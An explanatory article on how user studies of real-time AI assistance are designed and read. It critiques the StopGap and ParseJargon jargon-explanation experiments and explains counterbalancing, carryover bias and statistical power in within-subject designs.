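# How user studies evaluate real-time AI assistance, and what laboratory results leave out

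## What live AI help is and how a study tests it

Live AI help is assistance that an AI system gives during a task and in the context of that task. An example is a program that explains a word in a report while somebody is reading it, as opposed to a chatbot that summarises the report overnight. Software has offered this kind of help for decades, but mostly from material prepared in advance. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write an explanation or a piece of code within seconds for a situation nobody foresaw.

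To test whether live AI help benefits people, researchers usually run a small experiment. They invite about two dozen participants for about an hour each, have them do similar tasks with and without the assistant, and then give them a quiz, a questionnaire and an interview.

The form of the help can vary widely with the setting. When a finance colleague says "accrual" in a budget meeting, a card defining the term appears beside the video call. When a programmer saves a finished change to the project's history (a "commit"), a panel in the code editor offers to review it. Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, built such a feature and watched professionals use it. In a kitchen, someone making an unfamiliar dish wears glasses with a camera and a small display that shows the next instruction as the current step nears its end. Xu, Yang and colleagues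 (2026), in *Pro²Assist*, tested such glasses.

All of these examples are proactive help, because the system starts without being asked. With on-demand help, the user asks first, as when a programmer selects some code and types a question. *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (2026) traces proactive help to "mixed-initiative interaction", in which a person and a system can each take the lead in a shared task, a tradition that goes back to a 1999 paper by Eric Horvitz. *See, Foresee, Act* (2026) summarises the principle as balancing the benefit of helping against uncertainty and the disruption of interrupting.

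Proactive help can go wrong by interrupting too often or by staying silent when somebody needs it. *Ambient @ EgoProactive 2026* (2026) describes a contest that scores wearable assistants on both. A model receives video from the wearer's viewpoint and, after each stretch of about eight seconds, must output either "interrupt" with a short remark or "silent". The organisers grade the two choices separately and average the grades, so a model cannot do well by always choosing "silent". The videos are recordings, so the wearer never receives the help, and a good score shows only that the model's timing matched a reference.

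On-demand help spares people unwanted interruptions, but they have to start it themselves. *The Pen* (2026), a paper on an ear-worn assistant, uses the term "activation tax" for the time and attention that people spend just on starting to use a phone. If the help is a ten-second clarification, that effort can decide whether anyone bothers. People also have to know that they need help. Liu, Shah and colleagues (2025), who built a jargon explainer called StopGap, point out in *Exploring the Design Space of Real-time LLM Knowledge Support Systems* that somebody who wrongly believes they know a word will not look it up.

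### Why live help is harder to judge than a finished answer

Researchers can have an expert grade a finished answer, but grading a live suggestion this way misses most of what matters about it.

A live suggestion competes with the task for the user's attention. In *Assistance or Disruption?*, Pu, Xia and colleagues (2025) had 18 people write small programs with an assistant that could intervene without being asked. It intervened 398 times. Participants engaged with 212 of these interventions and ignored or failed to notice 138. The other 48 were disruptions, meaning that the participant stopped to look, found the intervention unhelpful and dismissed or undid it. An expert reading the 398 messages afterwards could judge which were correct, but not which had broken someone's concentration.

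Live help also goes out of date quickly. Zhang, Chen and Liu (2026) argue in *From Seeing to Acting*, a survey of smart-glasses research, that accurate components are not enough to show that a system is useful, because feedback can arrive "outside its useful time window". The glasses that Xu and colleagues tested needed about half a second to produce help on a fast graphics card and 4.5 seconds on a small portable computer. Most participants could tolerate a delay of several seconds. One who had done the task before saw no point in waiting for an instruction on a short, simple step, and another was still scooping peanut butter when the glasses indicated that the step was over. Yet 95% of participants rated the timing as excellent or acceptable, so a good summary rating does not rule out such failures.

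The value of help can also depend on what the user already knows. *Rethinking pre-training* describes what education researchers call the "expertise reversal effect", in which detailed explanations that help novices become redundant for people who know more, and may distract them. In one example from *Twelve Tips for Recognizing and Addressing the Adverse Effects of Medical Education*, adding text to animations helped novices, while experts did better without it. However, *The Effects of Question Prompts and Worked Examples* reports contradictory findings, including a study in which worked examples were particularly effective for students who already knew more.

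The smart-glasses results are consistent with the effect, though the study by Xu and colleagues had only 20 participants. Of these, 90% found the system useful, and those new to the task agreed most strongly. A few found the help lengthy or excessive, and most of them had done the task before. Since 60% of the participants were new to the task, a smaller share might well have found the same glasses useful if all of them had been practised cooks.

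### An hour in the laboratory

Liu and colleagues published the script of their sessions, which averaged 59 minutes, and its timings give a fair picture of the format.

The session opens with about five minutes of introduction and consent. Participants learn that they can stop at any time and what the researchers will record, then decide whether to take part. They often also learn which tool the researchers built, which is one reason to discount their later praise a little.

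Training takes about three minutes and is meant to ensure that participants can operate the assistant. If they can't, a poor result may reflect trouble with the controls more than the quality of the help. Training matters more for proactive help than for a search box because proactive help is less familiar. In the user study in *ProAgent* (2025), 90% of the 20 participants had never used a proactive assistant. Liu and colleagues trained participants directly before the task with the assistant, and Pu and colleagues gave a tutorial before each task.

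The participant then does the first task, such as watching a three-minute technical talk, in one *condition*, meaning one version of the set-up, for example without the assistant. This task shows how well people do in the condition they start with. The condition that researchers compare the assistant with is the *baseline*, which can include some help. In *Guided Reality* (2025), a study of step-by-step guidance in augmented reality (graphics laid over the user's view of the real world), the baseline was a motionless yellow arrow pointing at the part to use.

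A quiz and a questionnaire follow, and together they take about seven minutes. The quiz is meant to measure what the person took in, and the questionnaire how the task felt. Questionnaires consist largely of *Likert items*, questions answered on an ordered scale. Pu and colleagues had participants rate their experience, including how disrupted they felt, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The average disruption rating was 1.56 with on-demand help, and 4.61 and 3.78 with two versions of proactive help.

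The participant then does a similar task in the other condition, using different material because a second viewing of the same talk would mostly test memory. This is a *within-subject* design, in which each person experiences every condition, so researchers can compare how the same person does with and without the assistant. Anna, for example, might watch one talk with definitions and another without. Because people may do better the second time from practice, half of them start with the assistant and half without, which is called *counterbalancing*. In a *between-subject* design, each participant experiences only one condition and the researchers compare groups, so Anna might get the definitions while Ben does not.

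Participants then answer the same questions again, in the same wording, so that the researchers can subtract one set of answers from the other to see what changed.

The session ends with a debrief interview of about 15 minutes, in which researchers ask what the participant did, noticed and thought. The answers help explain the measured results. In *Guided Reality*, participants first watched recordings of themselves working, which helps people recall moments they would otherwise have forgotten.

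According to Liu and colleagues' timings, a participant spends between 6 and 14 minutes of the hour watching talks, and the rest goes to explanation and measurement.

Some studies of live AI help are exploratory. *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* (2026) describes sessions of 45 to 60 minutes in which 14 people explored a data dashboard while a researcher secretly wrote the assistant's messages, a set-up called a Wizard-of-Oz study. The study had no baseline because its aim was to learn how people experience proactive help and what they expect of it. Participants' enthusiasm in such a study is useful to a designer, but it cannot show that the help worked.

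### Reading the result

In a study by Kuo and colleagues, developers took an average of 45.4 seconds to interpret a proactive suggestion and 101.4 seconds to interpret a response they had asked for.

Researchers test for *statistical significance* to judge whether chance alone could plausibly explain a gap like this one. The researchers calculated p = 0.0016, which means that if the two kinds of help made no difference, a gap at least this large would turn up about 16 times in 10,000. By convention, most researchers call a result significant when p is below 0.05. A nonsignificant result does not prove that the assistant had no effect, since a small study can easily miss a real difference.

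*Effect size* is the size of the difference. Researchers often express it in standard deviations, a measure of how widely individual results scatter. If quiz scores have a standard deviation of two points and the assistant raises the average by one, the effect is half a standard deviation. Kuo and colleagues report a different measure, r = 0.533, on a scale where 0 means no effect, 1 is the maximum and anything above 0.5 conventionally counts as large.

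Two differences can both have very small p-values but differ greatly in size. *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (2025), a between-subject study with more than 500 people, asked participants to rate how far an assistant anticipated their needs. The average rating was 5.62 among those who received help unprompted, 5.05 among those who were only offered help, and 3.46 among those with reactive help (roughly, help on demand). Both lower averages differ from the first at p < 0.001. But the effect size, here roughly the share of the variation in ratings associated with a person's group, is 0.328 for the difference from reactive help and only 0.033, about a tenth as much, for the difference from offered help.

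Neither figure shows that a comparison is valid, meaning that it supports the conclusions drawn from it. *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 16 experts, uses the established division into construct, internal and external validity.

*Construct validity* is whether a measure captures what it is said to measure. Kuo and colleagues take the shorter interpretation time as a sign that well-timed suggestions fit the developer's thinking better. They may be right, but people also read quickly when a suggestion is simple or when they do not care much about it.

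A study has *internal validity* if it shows that the assistant caused the difference. Here the developers decided when to ask for help, and the questions people ask may be harder than the ones a system raises unprompted. If so, the difference in difficulty explains part of the 56-second gap. Pu and colleagues reduced this doubt by randomly assigning tasks to conditions, and they also found shorter interpretation times with proactive help (about 19 seconds versus 34.5).

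*External validity* is whether a study's result holds for other people, tasks and settings. Kuo and colleagues studied 15 professionals during five days of their own work, which is far closer to ordinary use than a laboratory exercise, but the study covered only one code editor and one kind of suggestion.

### Four things that "it helps" can mean

A claim that live AI help works may mean that people like it, understand more at the time, can do more later, or produce better work. Even within one study, some of these can be true while others are false.

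Bellos, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human-in-the-Loop Assistive AI Agents*, had 12 people carry out practical tasks such as making tea and applying a tourniquet. Each person did a task three times, once unassisted, once with paper instructions, and once with an AI agent that gave spoken and visual guidance through an augmented-reality headset. The researchers used all six possible orders of these conditions.

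Participants rated their satisfaction 3.0 out of 5 on average, and the relevance of the agent's answers 2.67. By these ratings alone, the headset looks mediocre.

However, 70% of people attempting a task for the first time succeeded with the agent, against 20% unassisted and about 29% with paper. Those using the agent were also slower, at 187 seconds against 106 unassisted. That delay matters little when making tea but could matter a good deal when applying a tourniquet. The agent's advantage over paper was also much smaller when measured by the share of steps with an error, which was 16.4% with the agent and 18.4% with paper.

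Finding out whether people can do more later requires a separate test without the assistant. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) describes studies in which participants solve a problem with an AI assistant and then a similar one alone. Bellos and colleagues ran repeated trials, which allow a rougher version of this test. People who had first used the agent succeeded 66.7% of the time when they then worked unassisted, compared with 20% for unassisted beginners. But they were now doing the task for at least the second time, so the fairer comparison is with people who had started with paper, 50% of whom succeeded unassisted. The difference of about 17 percentage points might be due to the agent, but the study had only 12 participants, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

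A quiz after a talk is meant to measure whether live help lets people understand more in the moment. Success at a task is a poor measure of that understanding. In the programming study by Pu and colleagues, participants passed all the tests in 50 of 54 attempts. But by then half of the participants had slipped into observing and reviewing the AI's code, and some reported that they understood the program less well.

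Participants in the same study felt more efficient with the proactive versions, but task times did not differ significantly between the conditions. The average task took 16 minutes and 46 seconds.

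## Two studies of jargon explanations during a talk

StopGap and ParseJargon explain technical terms during a talk. Their developers tested them similarly, on small groups of employees who watched recorded talks with and without the explanations. StopGap produced almost no measurable gain in understanding, while ParseJargon produced a large one, at least by the viewers' own ratings. Some of this difference probably comes from what the researchers compared each program with and what they counted as understanding.

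### StopGap

Liu and colleagues recruited 24 employees of one organisation, most of them early in their careers, with degrees in subjects such as business, statistics and English literature. None of them rated their familiarity with biology above 3 out of 5, and the average was about 1.9, so talks on cell biology were likely to contain words they didn't know.

The researchers used two talks about how cells divide, both by the same speaker and just under three minutes long. The talks came from Three Minute Thesis, a competition in which research students present their work to a general audience. To choose the terms, the researchers ran StopGap ten times and kept the words it picked out more than five times, which left nine per talk. They prepared the explanations in advance so everybody saw the same ones.

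Each explanation appeared on a card to the right of the video when the speaker used the term, and stayed there for at least five seconds. A card held a definition, a list, an image or a metaphor, whichever the researchers thought best suited the term. One metaphor they prepared compared polymerisation, in which small molecules join into a long one, to making a necklace out of paper clips. Participants could pause the video but not rewind it.

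In the baseline condition, participants watched a talk without StopGap but could pause it and look things up with Google, ChatGPT or whatever else they normally used. They had up to eight minutes for this, compared with six with StopGap. This baseline is a tougher test for StopGap than no help at all would be.

Half of the participants began with StopGap and half with the baseline, but the researchers do not seem to have varied which talk went with which condition. Their published questionnaire labels the quiz on the first talk "Without Using StopGap System" and the quiz on the second "Using StopGap System", and their appendix of explanations covers only terms from the second talk. If everyone saw the second talk with StopGap, the effect of the assistant can't be separated from any difference between the talks.

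The researchers tried to match the talks. People who did not know the subject rated the talks' difficulty at 3.2 and 3.4 out of 5, and the second talk had slightly longer sentences. A harder talk would make StopGap's results look worse, but an easier quiz would make them look better, and the researchers do not report checking whether the two quizzes were equally hard.

The table shows the averages for all 24 participants, with standard deviations in brackets. The last four rows come from an adapted version of the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire on how demanding a task felt. Higher numbers in those rows mean a heavier load.

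| Measure | Range | Without StopGap | With StopGap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz score | 0 to 4 | 3.25 (0.79) | 3.42 (0.83) |
| Gain in self-rated familiarity with the terms | −4 to 4 | 0.88 (0.85) | 1.04 (0.69) |
| Self-rated success in understanding | 1 to 21 | 12.71 (4.77) | 13.13 (3.77) |
| Mental demand | 1 to 21 | 14.75 (5.20) | 13.96 (4.66) |
| Stress or annoyance | 1 to 21 | 10.15 (5.68) | 10.58 (5.44) |
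| Feeling hurried or rushed | 1 to 21 | 12.67 (5.90) | 12.46 (5.46) |
| Effort to understand | 1 to 21 | 14.21 (5.71) | 11.63 (6.13) |

The difference in quiz scores is small. Participants gave 82 correct answers out of 96 with StopGap and 78 without it, or one extra correct answer for every six people. That is about a fifth of a standard deviation. Participants got four out of five questions right without StopGap, so there was not much room for improvement.

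Only the effort ratings differ noticeably, by 2.6 points, or a little over 0.4 standard deviations. Effort is also where one would most expect a difference, because participants had to find the definitions themselves when they didn't have StopGap.

Liu and colleagues compared the averages with t-tests, a standard significance test. They found no significant difference in workload or on any of the three measures of understanding. Yet they write in their introduction that StopGap "enhanced people's understanding of the video content" without observably increasing cognitive load. The first claim is stronger than the data support. The averages favour StopGap, but chance could easily produce differences this small. The second claim is more careful, though a study this small could miss a modest increase in load.

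The researchers also tested whether a talk's own pictures would compete with the cards, because a pilot participant had found the two together a strain. Twelve people watched the full videos and 12 heard only the sound. Without StopGap, the video group reported slightly less load on all four items than the sound-only group. With StopGap, the video group reported less mental demand and less effort but felt more rushed (13.0 against 11.9). With only 12 people in each group, these differences could easily be noise.

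Liu and colleagues call their study a "qualitative design probe", meaning that they gave people a prototype mainly to learn how they would want such help to work. They also write that the "limited sample size prohibits drawing definitive conclusions", so it would be unfair to treat the study simply as a trial that failed to find an effect. Participants spent much of each session discussing which kinds of explanation they preferred, and the paper's main product is a set of six design choices, such as whether the system or the user decides when an explanation appears.

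On average, participants rated how useful the help was at 3.67 out of 5. A researcher asked for this rating during the final interview, so politeness may have raised it a little. The rating doesn't necessarily conflict with the quiz results, because people can reasonably find a tool useful for saving them from searching, even if they would have understood the talk about as well without it.

### ParseJargon

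ParseJargon shows definitions in a sidebar during online meetings. Unlike StopGap, it can leave out terms that a particular listener probably knows. In *Breaking the Curse of Knowledge* (posted August 2025, revised June 2026), Song, Liu and colleagues tested whether leaving out those terms makes the definitions more helpful.

*Personalized Real-time Jargon Support for Online Meetings* (Song, Au and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, describes a diary study that shows why people might want such a tool. For two weeks, 16 professionals at a technology company wrote down unfamiliar terms from their meetings, 123 in all, and what they did about each one. Their most common response, for 45.5% of the terms, was to wait for an explanation, which they also found least helpful (3.11 out of 5). They rated asking the speaker, either on the spot or afterwards, at about 4.4 to 4.5, but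 they asked about only 13% of the terms, partly because interrupting felt impolite. When a term came from somebody else's field, they asked less than 4% of the time.

For the controlled experiment, Song and colleagues recruited seven interns from different teams at the same company, in fields ranging from quantum physics to civil engineering. Each intern recorded a ten-minute talk about their current project and then watched the other six talks. This gave 42 viewings, 14 in each of three conditions.

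In the baseline condition, participants saw the talk with a running transcript. In the generic condition, they also saw definitions of every term that GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, flagged as one a listener might not fully understand. In the personalised condition, the model also received a one-sentence description of the viewer's education and job, and removed terms the viewer probably knew. In a talk about deep learning and earth science, for example, someone who works on computer vision would see a definition of "remote sensing" but not of "segmentation".

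Participants attended two sessions at least a day apart and watched three talks in each, one per condition. In every condition, they could search the web or ask a chatbot, but they could not pause the talk because the researchers wanted to imitate a live meeting. Anyone who looked something up therefore risked missing what came next.

After each talk, participants rated their experience and wrote a one-sentence takeaway and a one-sentence question. The speaker graded both sentences anonymously for clarity, relevance and depth. All measures in the table run from 1 to 5.

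| Measure | No support | Generic | Personalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in own understanding | 3.07 | 3.79 | 4.29 |
| Engagement | 3.93 | 3.64 | 4.29 |
| Perceived value of the presented work | 3.57 | 3.93 | 4.43 |
| Helpfulness of the explanations | – | 3.93 | 4.64 |
| Presenter's grade for clarity | 4.18 | 4.21 | 4.36 |
| Presenter's grade for relevance | 3.64 | 4.43 | 4.39 |
| Presenter's grade for depth | 3.25 | 3.68 | 4.04 |

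Confidence rose with generic definitions and further with personalised ones. Both increases were statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons, although the 14 ratings in each condition came from only seven people. Confidence was about 1.25 standard deviations higher with personalised support than with no support, which is a very large difference. In StopGap, the corresponding difference in self-rated understanding was about a tenth of a standard deviation.

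The presenters' grades show a similar but less consistent pattern. Takeaways and questions were significantly more relevant with either kind of definition than with none, and personalisation added nothing. Depth differed significantly only between personalised definitions and no definitions. Clarity hardly changed, and Song and colleagues suggest that it depends more on how well people write than on how well they understood the talk.

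The schedule of viewings raises a doubt similar to the one about StopGap's talks. The researchers rotated the order of the conditions, but their published schedule spreads the talks unevenly across them. Nobody watched the first intern's talk with personalised definitions, the fourth's without support, or the seventh's with generic definitions. If some talks were easier to follow, or some presenters graded more generously, part of the difference between conditions could come from that. The schedule may contain an error, because the researchers state in a later paper that two participants watched each talk with personalised support.

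### How generic help could raise comprehension and lower engagement

With generic definitions, participants felt more confident that they had understood the talk, but their average engagement fell from 3.93 to 3.64. Both can happen at once because a person can take in enough by the end to feel confident, even if the speaker was harder to follow.

In the generic condition, the sidebar defined an average of 22.6 terms per talk, or about one every 27 seconds. Participants later reviewed the list and marked about ten of the terms as helpful. The other twelve were a distraction, since participants had to glance at each new definition to find out that they did not need it. The sidebar also had no minimum display time at this stage, so a definition someone wanted could disappear before they finished reading it. In interviews, six of the seven participants described the number of definitions as overwhelming.

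Personalisation cut the list to 9.7 terms per talk, about one a minute, and raised the share that participants rated helpful from 47% to 78%. Unhelpful terms fell from about twelve per talk to two. But helpful terms also fell, from 10.3 to 7.6, so the filter probably removed some definitions that people would have wanted. Participants still felt more confident with the shorter list, which may mean that a lack of attention had limited them more than a lack of definitions.

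But frequency alone does not explain the overload. StopGap showed nine explanations in under three minutes, or about one every 19 seconds, with no clear rise in reported workload. Its users could pause the video, and because few of them knew much biology, they probably saw fewer explanations they didn't need.

It is also unclear whether engagement really fell. The 14 engagement ratings add up to 55 without support and 51 with generic definitions, so a single rating that dropped from 5 to 1 would account for the whole difference, which is far from significant (p = 0.74). The gap between generic and personalised support is larger but also not significant (p = 0.07). The interviews are better evidence than the engagement ratings that too many definitions put people off.

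Even so, Song and colleagues write in the 2025 text that personalised support significantly improved engagement, comprehension and perceived value. Their test of engagement against the baseline gives p = 0.27. As with StopGap, the summary is more favourable than the statistics.

### What the 2026 versions added

*ParseJargon* (Song, Au and colleagues, 2026), a shorter paper for a computational linguistics conference in July 2026, reports the same averages for confidence, engagement and perceived value, and the same shares of helpful terms, but leaves out the presenters' grades. In places, it also describes the effect on engagement more cautiously, saying that personalised support "maintained" it.

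The conference paper also explains why the researchers have no figure for the terms that ParseJargon missed. The 78% covers only the terms that appeared in the sidebar, so a program could score 100% by defining one helpful term and ignoring twenty others that the listener needed. The researchers had asked participants to note any terms they still did not understand, but some found taking notes distracting. The notes also mixed terms that ParseJargon had missed with terms whose definitions were inadequate or had disappeared too soon. The experiment therefore shows that personalisation removed a lot of clutter, but not how much useful help it also removed.

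A new speed test suggests that the software could keep up with a live meeting. When a piece of the transcript contained a term to define, the software typically took 1.6 seconds to produce personalised definitions, and at least 3.45 seconds in the slowest 5% of cases. A piece of transcript typically stayed on screen for about four seconds.

In the June 2026 revision of *Breaking the Curse of Knowledge*, listeners can also give feedback on terms during a meeting and carry a glossary-based profile from one meeting to another. Both forms of personalisation address a weakness of the one-sentence profile. One participant in the experiment had once launched a start-up and knew the business vocabulary in a colleague's talk, but the profile did not mention the start-up, so ParseJargon defined those terms anyway.

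The researchers tested the new features by simulation, using data they had already collected from the seven interns. Such a simulation can show whether ParseJargon would choose terms better, but finding out whether people would then understand more would take a new experiment with new viewings.

### What each study counted as comprehension

Liu and colleagues measured comprehension mainly with four multiple-choice questions per talk. One was about what microtubules, tiny tubes inside a cell, do during cell division. The right answer was that they build a structure that separates the duplicated genes, and the wrong ones included storing genetic information and enhancing the absorption of nutrients. Scores on this kind of quiz don't depend on how participants felt about StopGap. But the quiz tests whether people can recognise a point from the talk, which is fairly undemanding, and some of the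 wrong answers are easy to rule out.

The quiz also overlapped with the explanations. Another question asked what tubulin genes do, and the right answer was that they provide structure and support, like a skeleton. One of the researchers' prepared explanations describes microtubules in very similar terms, so someone who remembered an explanation like it could have answered correctly without following the speaker's argument.

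Song and colleagues' main measure was the question "How confident do you feel in your understanding of the presentation?", and they did not use a quiz. Participants could see whether they were getting definitions when they answered, so anyone who expected definitions to help may well have felt more confident after seeing some.

The presenters' grades are a useful check on those ratings because the presenters know the subject. The grades also come closer than a quiz to measuring what matters at work, where people need to ask sensible questions about each other's projects, and this is the reason Song and colleagues give for using them.

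But the grades have a weakness too, because the sidebar gave participants technical terms they could reuse. After a talk about predicting the properties of the ocean surface, one participant without support wrote only that it was about using AI to understand how ocean surfaces behave. Another, with personalised definitions, wrote that "FNO" (a Fourier neural operator, the type of model in the talk) can handle inputs and outputs of different sizes. The second takeaway is more specific and may well reflect better understanding, but the participant might also have written it by reusing key terms displayed beside the video.

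Besides the choice of measure, two differences may help explain why ParseJargon did so much better. Its participants could not pause to look things up, so their baseline was less comfortable than StopGap's. They also watched ten-minute talks about specialised projects, while StopGap's participants watched prize-winning talks for a general audience, which probably needed less explaining.

Still, ParseJargon's largest effect is on confidence, and people's impressions of a tool can differ sharply from their test results. In *More AI Assistance Reduces Cognitive Engagement* (2025), a study of AI help with lecture notes, participants gave the most automated version the highest usability ratings but scored lowest on comprehension when they used it.

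## Testing the same people with and without the assistant

In both jargon studies, every participant watched talks with and without explanations. Researchers often choose this within-subject design because people differ so much in ability. A good listener might answer four questions out of four without help, while a weaker one answers two with it. The assistant could look harmful if these two people were in separate groups, but most of the difference in ability cancels out when each person is tested both with and without it. *Do It For Me vs. Do It With Me* (2025), which compares two AI assistants for complex software, gives this reason for its design.

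How many participants this saves depends on the correlation between people's scores with the assistant and their scores without it. A correlation of 0 means that one score doesn't help predict the other, and a correlation of 1 means that it predicts the other exactly. If the correlation is r, a within-subject study needs (1 − r)/2 times as many people as a between-subject study of equal precision. It needs half as many at a correlation of 0, because everybody provides two scores, and a quarter as many at 0.5. In *Anterograde interference emerges along a gradient as a function of task similarity*, a study of how learning one task interferes with learning another, 24 participants each did every condition, which was enough to detect a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations. A between-subject study would have needed two groups of 46 to detect the same difference.

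Partly for this reason, small studies are common. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (2026) cites a 2016 finding that the median user study at CHI, the leading conference on human-computer interaction, had 20 participants. In *Crossover Designs in Software Engineering Experiments*, Frattini, Fucci and Vegas (2024) reviewed 67 experiments in which people tried several methods in different orders, and found a median of 21 participants.

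The design also creates a problem that separate groups don't have, which is that whatever people do first can affect what they do next.

### Arranging the tasks

Counterbalancing the order spreads the effects of practice and tiredness evenly over both conditions. But the two tasks also differ, so researchers need to vary which task people do with the assistant, which gives four sequences.

| Group | First | Second |
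|---|---|---|
| 1 | Task A with the assistant | Task B without |
| 2 | Task A without | Task B with the assistant |
| 3 | Task B with the assistant | Task A without |
| 4 | Task B without | Task A with the assistant |

In *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026), researchers randomly assigned programmers to these four groups. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), participants reviewed six pieces of code, two in each of three sizes, and the researchers had each piece reviewed equally often with and without AI. If Liu and colleagues had rotated StopGap's two talks this way, an easier talk or quiz would have helped both conditions equally.

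Matching the tasks beforehand is useful but can't replace rotation. In *Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), 20 people answered questions about a simulated factory, using either a chatbot or a dashboard of charts. The researchers scored each task's complexity with a published formula, and both of the harder tasks scored 9. Yet people took about half as long with the chatbot as with the dashboard on one of these tasks, and about 30% longer on the other, though the second difference could easily be due to chance. A study that used only one of these tasks could have reached a quite different conclusion about speed.

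With many tasks, researchers can simply draw lots for each one, as the AI evaluation organisation METR did in a study of software developers.

Three conditions can come in six orders, and four conditions in 24. A study with four conditions needs a multiple of 24 participants to use every order equally often, which is the reason for the sample size in *Anterograde interference*. A *Latin square* needs fewer orders. It is a set in which each condition appears once in every position, such as ABC, BCA and CAB.

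These three orders balance the position of each condition, but not which condition comes immediately before it. B comes directly after A in two of them, and A never comes directly after B. Song and colleagues' study of ParseJargon seems to have had this problem. According to their published schedule, every sitting followed the same cycle (no support, generic definitions, personalised definitions, then no support again), and only the starting point varied. Personalised definitions therefore came straight after generic ones in 10 of their 14 viewings, and first in the other four. People who had just sat through a sidebar overloaded with generic definitions may have rated the shorter personalised list more highly out of relief. In nine of the 14 viewings without support, participants had just lost their personalised definitions, which may have made the baseline feel worse. With 14 sittings,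 the researchers could have used all six possible orders.

Some researchers deliberately keep the order fixed. In *From Overload to Convergence* (2026), 32 people negotiated with an AI, all using a basic interface before one with a visual decision aid. The researchers argue that this is more rigorous than counterbalancing for their question. A fixed order stops the aid from influencing the baseline, but people also had more practice by the time they got the aid, so the design cannot separate the effect of practice from the effect of the aid.

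Figliè and colleagues had a better reason for fixing part of the order in their study. Everyone did the easy tasks before the hard ones, because the hard tasks included the same kind of look-up and doing them first would have made the easy ones trivial. This makes it difficult to say how much of the difference between easy and hard tasks came from difficulty and how much from practice. But the researchers varied whether people started with the chatbot or the dashboard, so their main comparison, between those two tools, did not have the same problem.

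### When the first task changes the second

Counterbalancing removes the effect of practice, but it does not always remove *carryover*, the effect of an earlier condition on performance in a later one.

Suppose that without help people would average B1 on the first task and B2 on the second, and that the assistant's true effect is to add T. Let cA be the change in unassisted scores caused by having the assistant first, and let cB be the change in assisted scores caused by doing the baseline first.

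| Group | First task | Second task | Assisted minus unassisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted first | B1 + T | B2 + cA | T + B1 − B2 − cA |
| Unassisted first | B1 | B2 + T + cB | T + B2 − B1 + cB |

With half of the people in each group, the study's estimate is the average of the two differences in the last column. B1 and B2 cancel, which is what counterbalancing is for, and the estimate becomes

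T + (cB − cA)/2.

On average, the estimated benefit equals the true benefit plus half the amount by which carryover from the baseline exceeds carryover from the assistant. Liu and Zhang (2026) prove this in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments* for the general case, in which both the benefit and the carryover vary from person to person. Carryover does not bias the estimate if it is equal in both directions.

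For example, suppose people without help average 3.0 points in the first task and 3.1 in the second, and the assistant adds 0.5. Suppose also that people who use the assistant first score 0.4 lower in their second task than they otherwise would, perhaps because they have stopped working out terms for themselves. They average 3.5 with the assistant and then 2.7 without it, a difference of 0.8. People who start without the assistant average 3.0 and then 3.6 with it, a difference of 0.6. The study's estimate is the average of the two differences, 0.7, which overstates the benefit by 40%.

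Now suppose that people learn from the help and score 0.4 *higher* in their later unassisted task. The assisted-first group averages 3.5 both times, so it shows no benefit. The other group still shows a benefit of 0.6, and averaging the two groups gives an estimate of 0.3. An assistant can therefore look less useful than one that teaches nothing, because what people learn from it also raises their unassisted scores.

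People are especially likely to learn in this way when they repeat the same task. Participants did so in the headset study by Bellos and colleagues, who therefore looked at first and repeated attempts separately. Using different material each time reduces the problem, but people may still learn how to listen for definitions or come to rely on them. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) adds that effects can build up or reverse with repeated use, because earlier experience with AI changes how people process later help.

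In medicine, researchers often leave a "washout" period between treatments so that the first drug can leave the body. People can't unlearn a skill in the same way. Of the 67 experiments that Frattini and colleagues reviewed, only three had a washout period, and only two included carryover from one treatment to the next in their statistical analysis. All 67 came from papers that cited guidelines on these problems, so the field as a whole probably does worse.

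Researchers sometimes check for carryover after collecting the data. *ParallelPilot* (2026), which describes a tool for supervising several AI coding tasks at once, compares 16 people's ratings from their first and second sessions. None of the five comparisons showed a significant difference, but the paper notes that such a small sample "does not rule out learning or carryover effects".

This check also has a problem that a larger sample would not solve. In the notation above, the average change from the first session to the second is B2 − B1 + (cA + cB)/2, which depends on the sum of the two carryovers, while the bias depends on their difference. If one carryover were +0.4 and the other −0.4, the check would detect no carryover, but the estimated benefit would be wrong by 0.4.

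A more suitable test for carryover compares the assistant's apparent benefit in the first task with its apparent benefit in the second. But Liu and Zhang show that under ordinary conditions this test has less statistical power than a test for the benefit itself that uses only the first task. In a survey experiment with 453 people, an effect of 0.20 points on a three-point scale could be reliably detected from first-task answers alone, while the carryover test could reliably detect only a gap of 0.34 or more. A study large enough for a trustworthy carryover test is therefore large enough to measure the benefit without the second task.

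They recommend asking how much carryover would overturn the result. Let t be the estimated benefit divided by its standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary by chance from one sample to another. The result stops being significant once the carryover gap (cB − cA) reaches 2 × (1 − 1.96/t) times the estimated benefit. With t = 6, the gap would have to be 1.35 times the benefit, which is unlikely. With t = 2.5, which is fairly typical for a small study with a significant result, a gap of 0.43 times the benefit is enough.

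Across the eight papers that Liu and Zhang examined, the size of the gap, in either direction, averaged about 0.35 times the estimated effect. These were social-science studies, and live help could easily have a stronger lasting effect than a survey question does. So the findings of most of their large studies hold up, but those of an AI assistant study with two dozen people and a p-value of 0.02 may not.

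### How many people a study needs

*Statistical power* is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. For two conditions and the usual 0.05 threshold, the number of people needed is roughly

7.85 × (standard deviation of the differences / benefit)².

Each person's difference is their assisted score minus their unassisted score. The standard deviation of these differences depends on r, the correlation between the two scores. If the assisted and unassisted scores have standard deviations s1 and s2, the standard deviation of the differences is √(s1² + s2² − 2 × r × s1 × s2).

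On StopGap's quiz, the average scores with and without the assistant differed by 0.17 points, and the standard deviations were 0.79 and 0.83. Liu and colleagues do not report the correlation between each person's two scores. If it was 0.5, the differences between those scores had a standard deviation of about 0.81, and a study would need about 190 people to have 80% power to detect a benefit of this size. At that correlation, a study with 24 people, as this one had, could reliably detect only a benefit of about half a point or more.

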